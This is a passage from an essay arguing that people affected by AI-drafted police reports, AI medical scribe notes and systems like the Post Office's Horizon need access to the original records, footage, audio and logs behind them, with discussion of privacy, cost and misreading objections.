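The county's prosecutors have suggested a longer disclaimer stating that the officer used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for things like grammar and formatting. That may be true of some tools, but Draft One composes the narrative, so an officer who used it could hardly sign the disclaimer truthfully. Even if the disclaimer were accurate, the court would have to take the officer's word for it unless it could check the first draft.

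The drafts would also help researchers find out whether the software makes reports worse. In a study by Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, 92 experienced reviewers rated police reports without knowing which ones AI had helped write. According to his summary, quoted by the ACLU of North Dakota, the reviewers found no reliable difference in overall quality but rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). Accuracy was one of six ratings, so a single significant result could be chance, but all six were worse for the AI-assisted reports, and the result deserves a follow-up.

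Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, warns that a company like Axon, which sells both Tasers and report-writing software, could train the software to describe its equipment favourably. Having a motive to do this is not evidence that any company has done it. Such bias might not stand out in any single report, but researchers could look for it by comparing many drafts with the footage.

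### The recording behind a doctor's note

Many doctors now let software listen to appointments and write the notes, so they don't have to type in front of patients or after hours. The doctor reviews and signs the note, and the recording may then be deleted, depending on the product and the hospital.

In October 2024, Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann of the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a transcription tool from Nabla. The tool was based on Whisper, an OpenAI speech recognition system that sometimes invented text, including a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics" in one transcript. Nabla erased the original audio, citing data safety. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". His objection still applies, even though speech recognition has improved since then. Abridge, a competitor,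 lets doctors click on part of a note to find the matching part of the conversation.

The case for deleting the audio is serious. Patients tell doctors about affairs, drug use and relatives' illnesses, and a good note leaves out most of it, so the theft of recordings would do much more harm than the theft of notes. Patients may hold back if they know that the hospital keeps the recordings, and doctors may worry that lawyers will search years of them for one careless phrase. Medicine also managed for a long time with notes alone, but doctors wrote those notes themselves and had to remember the visit to do so. A doctor who approves 20 generated notes at the end of the day may not remember whether a patient said the pain began two days or two weeks ago.

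In a lawsuit filed against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego in November 2025, a patient alleged that his doctor had used Abridge to record his appointment without asking, and that the note from the visit said he had agreed. He objected to the recording, but it might also be the best evidence that nobody asked him.

Hospitals could keep the audio until perhaps 30 days after the patient first has access to the note. The patient could then report a mistake while the recording is still available to check, and the hospital wouldn't keep a permanent archive. But audio doesn't capture what the doctor saw or felt during an examination, so it can't settle every dispute about a note.

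### The Post Office and Horizon

The worst known case of people who couldn't see the records behind a figure involved no AI. From 1999 the British Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system made by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, regularly counted their cash and stock. If they had less than Horizon calculated they should, the Post Office demanded the difference, although the standard contract made them liable only for losses caused by their own carelessness or error.

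The High Court examined the Horizon system in *Bates v Post Office*, a case brought by 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters. Mr Justice Fraser wrote in his December 2019 judgment that sub-postmasters could print lists of their branch's transactions, but only for a matter of weeks, and had no access to the central systems. The technical experts for both sides agreed that a sub-postmaster could find the causes of some shortfalls from these reports, but that others might be impossible to identify from the branch. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, so the sub-postmaster had to accept it on screen and phone a helpline.

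Two of the faults examined in court show the difference between what a branch could and couldn't see:

- In 2015 a sub-postmistress connected with the Dalmellington branch in Scotland recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which left her apparently £24,000 short. She could at least see the extra entries. Fujitsu then found 112 similar cases over five years.
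- In 2010 a different fault affected about 60 branches. Their own screens showed that the accounts balanced, while the central records still contained a discrepancy. Reading the branch's records more carefully would not have revealed it.

Fujitsu had much better evidence. It kept an archive of every branch's transactions for audits, a log of known errors, and thousands of reports on individual faults. Sub-postmasters couldn't search any of it. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for extracts from the archive, but its contract covered only a limited number of requests a year, and it had to pay for more. It often demanded money from sub-postmasters, and sometimes prosecuted them, without getting the extracts. During the lawsuit, the Post Office at first resisted handing over the error log, which turned out to be some of the most important evidence.

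Fujitsu's staff could also add or change transactions in a branch's accounts remotely, without the sub-postmaster knowing. In the first version of Horizon, some of the added transactions looked as if they had been made at the branch. The Post Office had denied for years that such remote changes were possible.

English courts made the position worse by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him, and in 2007 he had to defend himself without a lawyer. He lost, was ordered to pay about £25,000 plus £321,000 in costs, and went bankrupt.

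Fraser concluded that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its faults had repeatedly caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office had already agreed to pay the 555 claimants £57.75 million, but most of it went to legal costs and the firm that funded the case, leaving them about £12 million. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash hundreds more. By mid-2025 the government and the Post Office had paid more than £1 billion in compensation.

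The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that about 1,000 people had been prosecuted and convicted, and that at least 13 may have killed themselves as a result. Some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the first version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate.

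The case is a warning for people who use agents because the organisation that demanded the money also controlled access to the data that could have proved it wrong, and it had reasons not to check. The same could happen if a landlord or a bank lets an agent calculate what people owe and keeps the logs to itself. The case does not show how often agents make mistakes. The software was also not the only cause, since managers and lawyers chose to pursue people and withhold evidence.

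A complete download of their own transactions might have saved sub-postmasters with duplicate entries, but not those whose branch screens looked normal. They also needed the fault reports and an expert to read them. The design firm's owner is in a much better position because the bank keeps separate records of the firm's payments. Sub-postmasters could check Horizon only against the cash in the till, and the Post Office took any difference as proof that they had lost or stolen money.

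### Privacy, cost and misreading

None of this shows that everyone should be able to see every record. One person's file usually contains information about others. Footage of a domestic dispute, for example, may show the victim, her children and the inside of her home, and the person requesting it may be the person she fears.

People can also use a right of access to steal someone else's data. In *GDPArrrrr* (2019), James Pavur and Casey Knerr tested this by having Pavur send GDPR requests to 150 organisations in Knerr's name, with her consent. Of the 83 that held data about her, about a quarter sent it without properly checking who was asking. Organisations can prevent most of this by answering only through an account the person already uses. For sensitive footage, a court can let a lawyer or an expert inspect the original without giving anyone a copy. Both solutions are imperfect, but they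 are better than deleting evidence that an accused person may need.

The objection about cost is stronger for some records than for others. An 800-word police draft is about five kilobytes, so a department that writes 100,000 reports a year could store all the first drafts in half a gigabyte. Finding records, removing other people's details and answering questions about them is the expensive part. Axon's product manager complained about disclosure, not storage. Video is more expensive to keep, and an hour of footage can take several hours to redact.

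A sensible rule would make whoever relies on a record against someone pay to produce the original. Rule 1006 already works roughly this way, because a party that wants to use a summary has to make the documents available. Requests made out of curiosity could carry a fee or wait longer. Under this rule, the Post Office would have had to get Fujitsu's data before suing Castleton. It would have paid for more requests but probably brought fewer cases.

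The last objection is that ordinary people will misread what they find. A patient may panic at a harmless abnormality, or a defendant may take a gap in a log for a cover-up. Doctors expected such problems when three American health systems first let patients read their doctors' notes online. *Inviting Patients to Read Their Doctors' Notes* (Tom Delbanco, Jan Walker and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 5,391 patients who had opened at least one note. Between 1 and 8 percent, depending on the site, said the notes had confused, worried or offended them, while more than three-quarters felt more in control of their care. Few doctors reported longer appointments.

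Sigall Bell and colleagues (2020) surveyed 22,889 patients who had read their notes, and 21 percent said they had found an error. Of those, 42 percent considered it serious. The true rate may be lower, because nobody checked these reports against a recording and only about a fifth of the patients invited to take the survey answered. Some of the reported errors will have been misreadings. But a complaint that the note lists the wrong knee is usually easy to answer, and may well be right.

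The objection has more force for technical records. Few sub-postmasters could have understood Fujitsu's fault reports, and a defendant would have the same trouble with a spectrometer file. They would need the right to give the original to an expert they choose, and often help paying for one.
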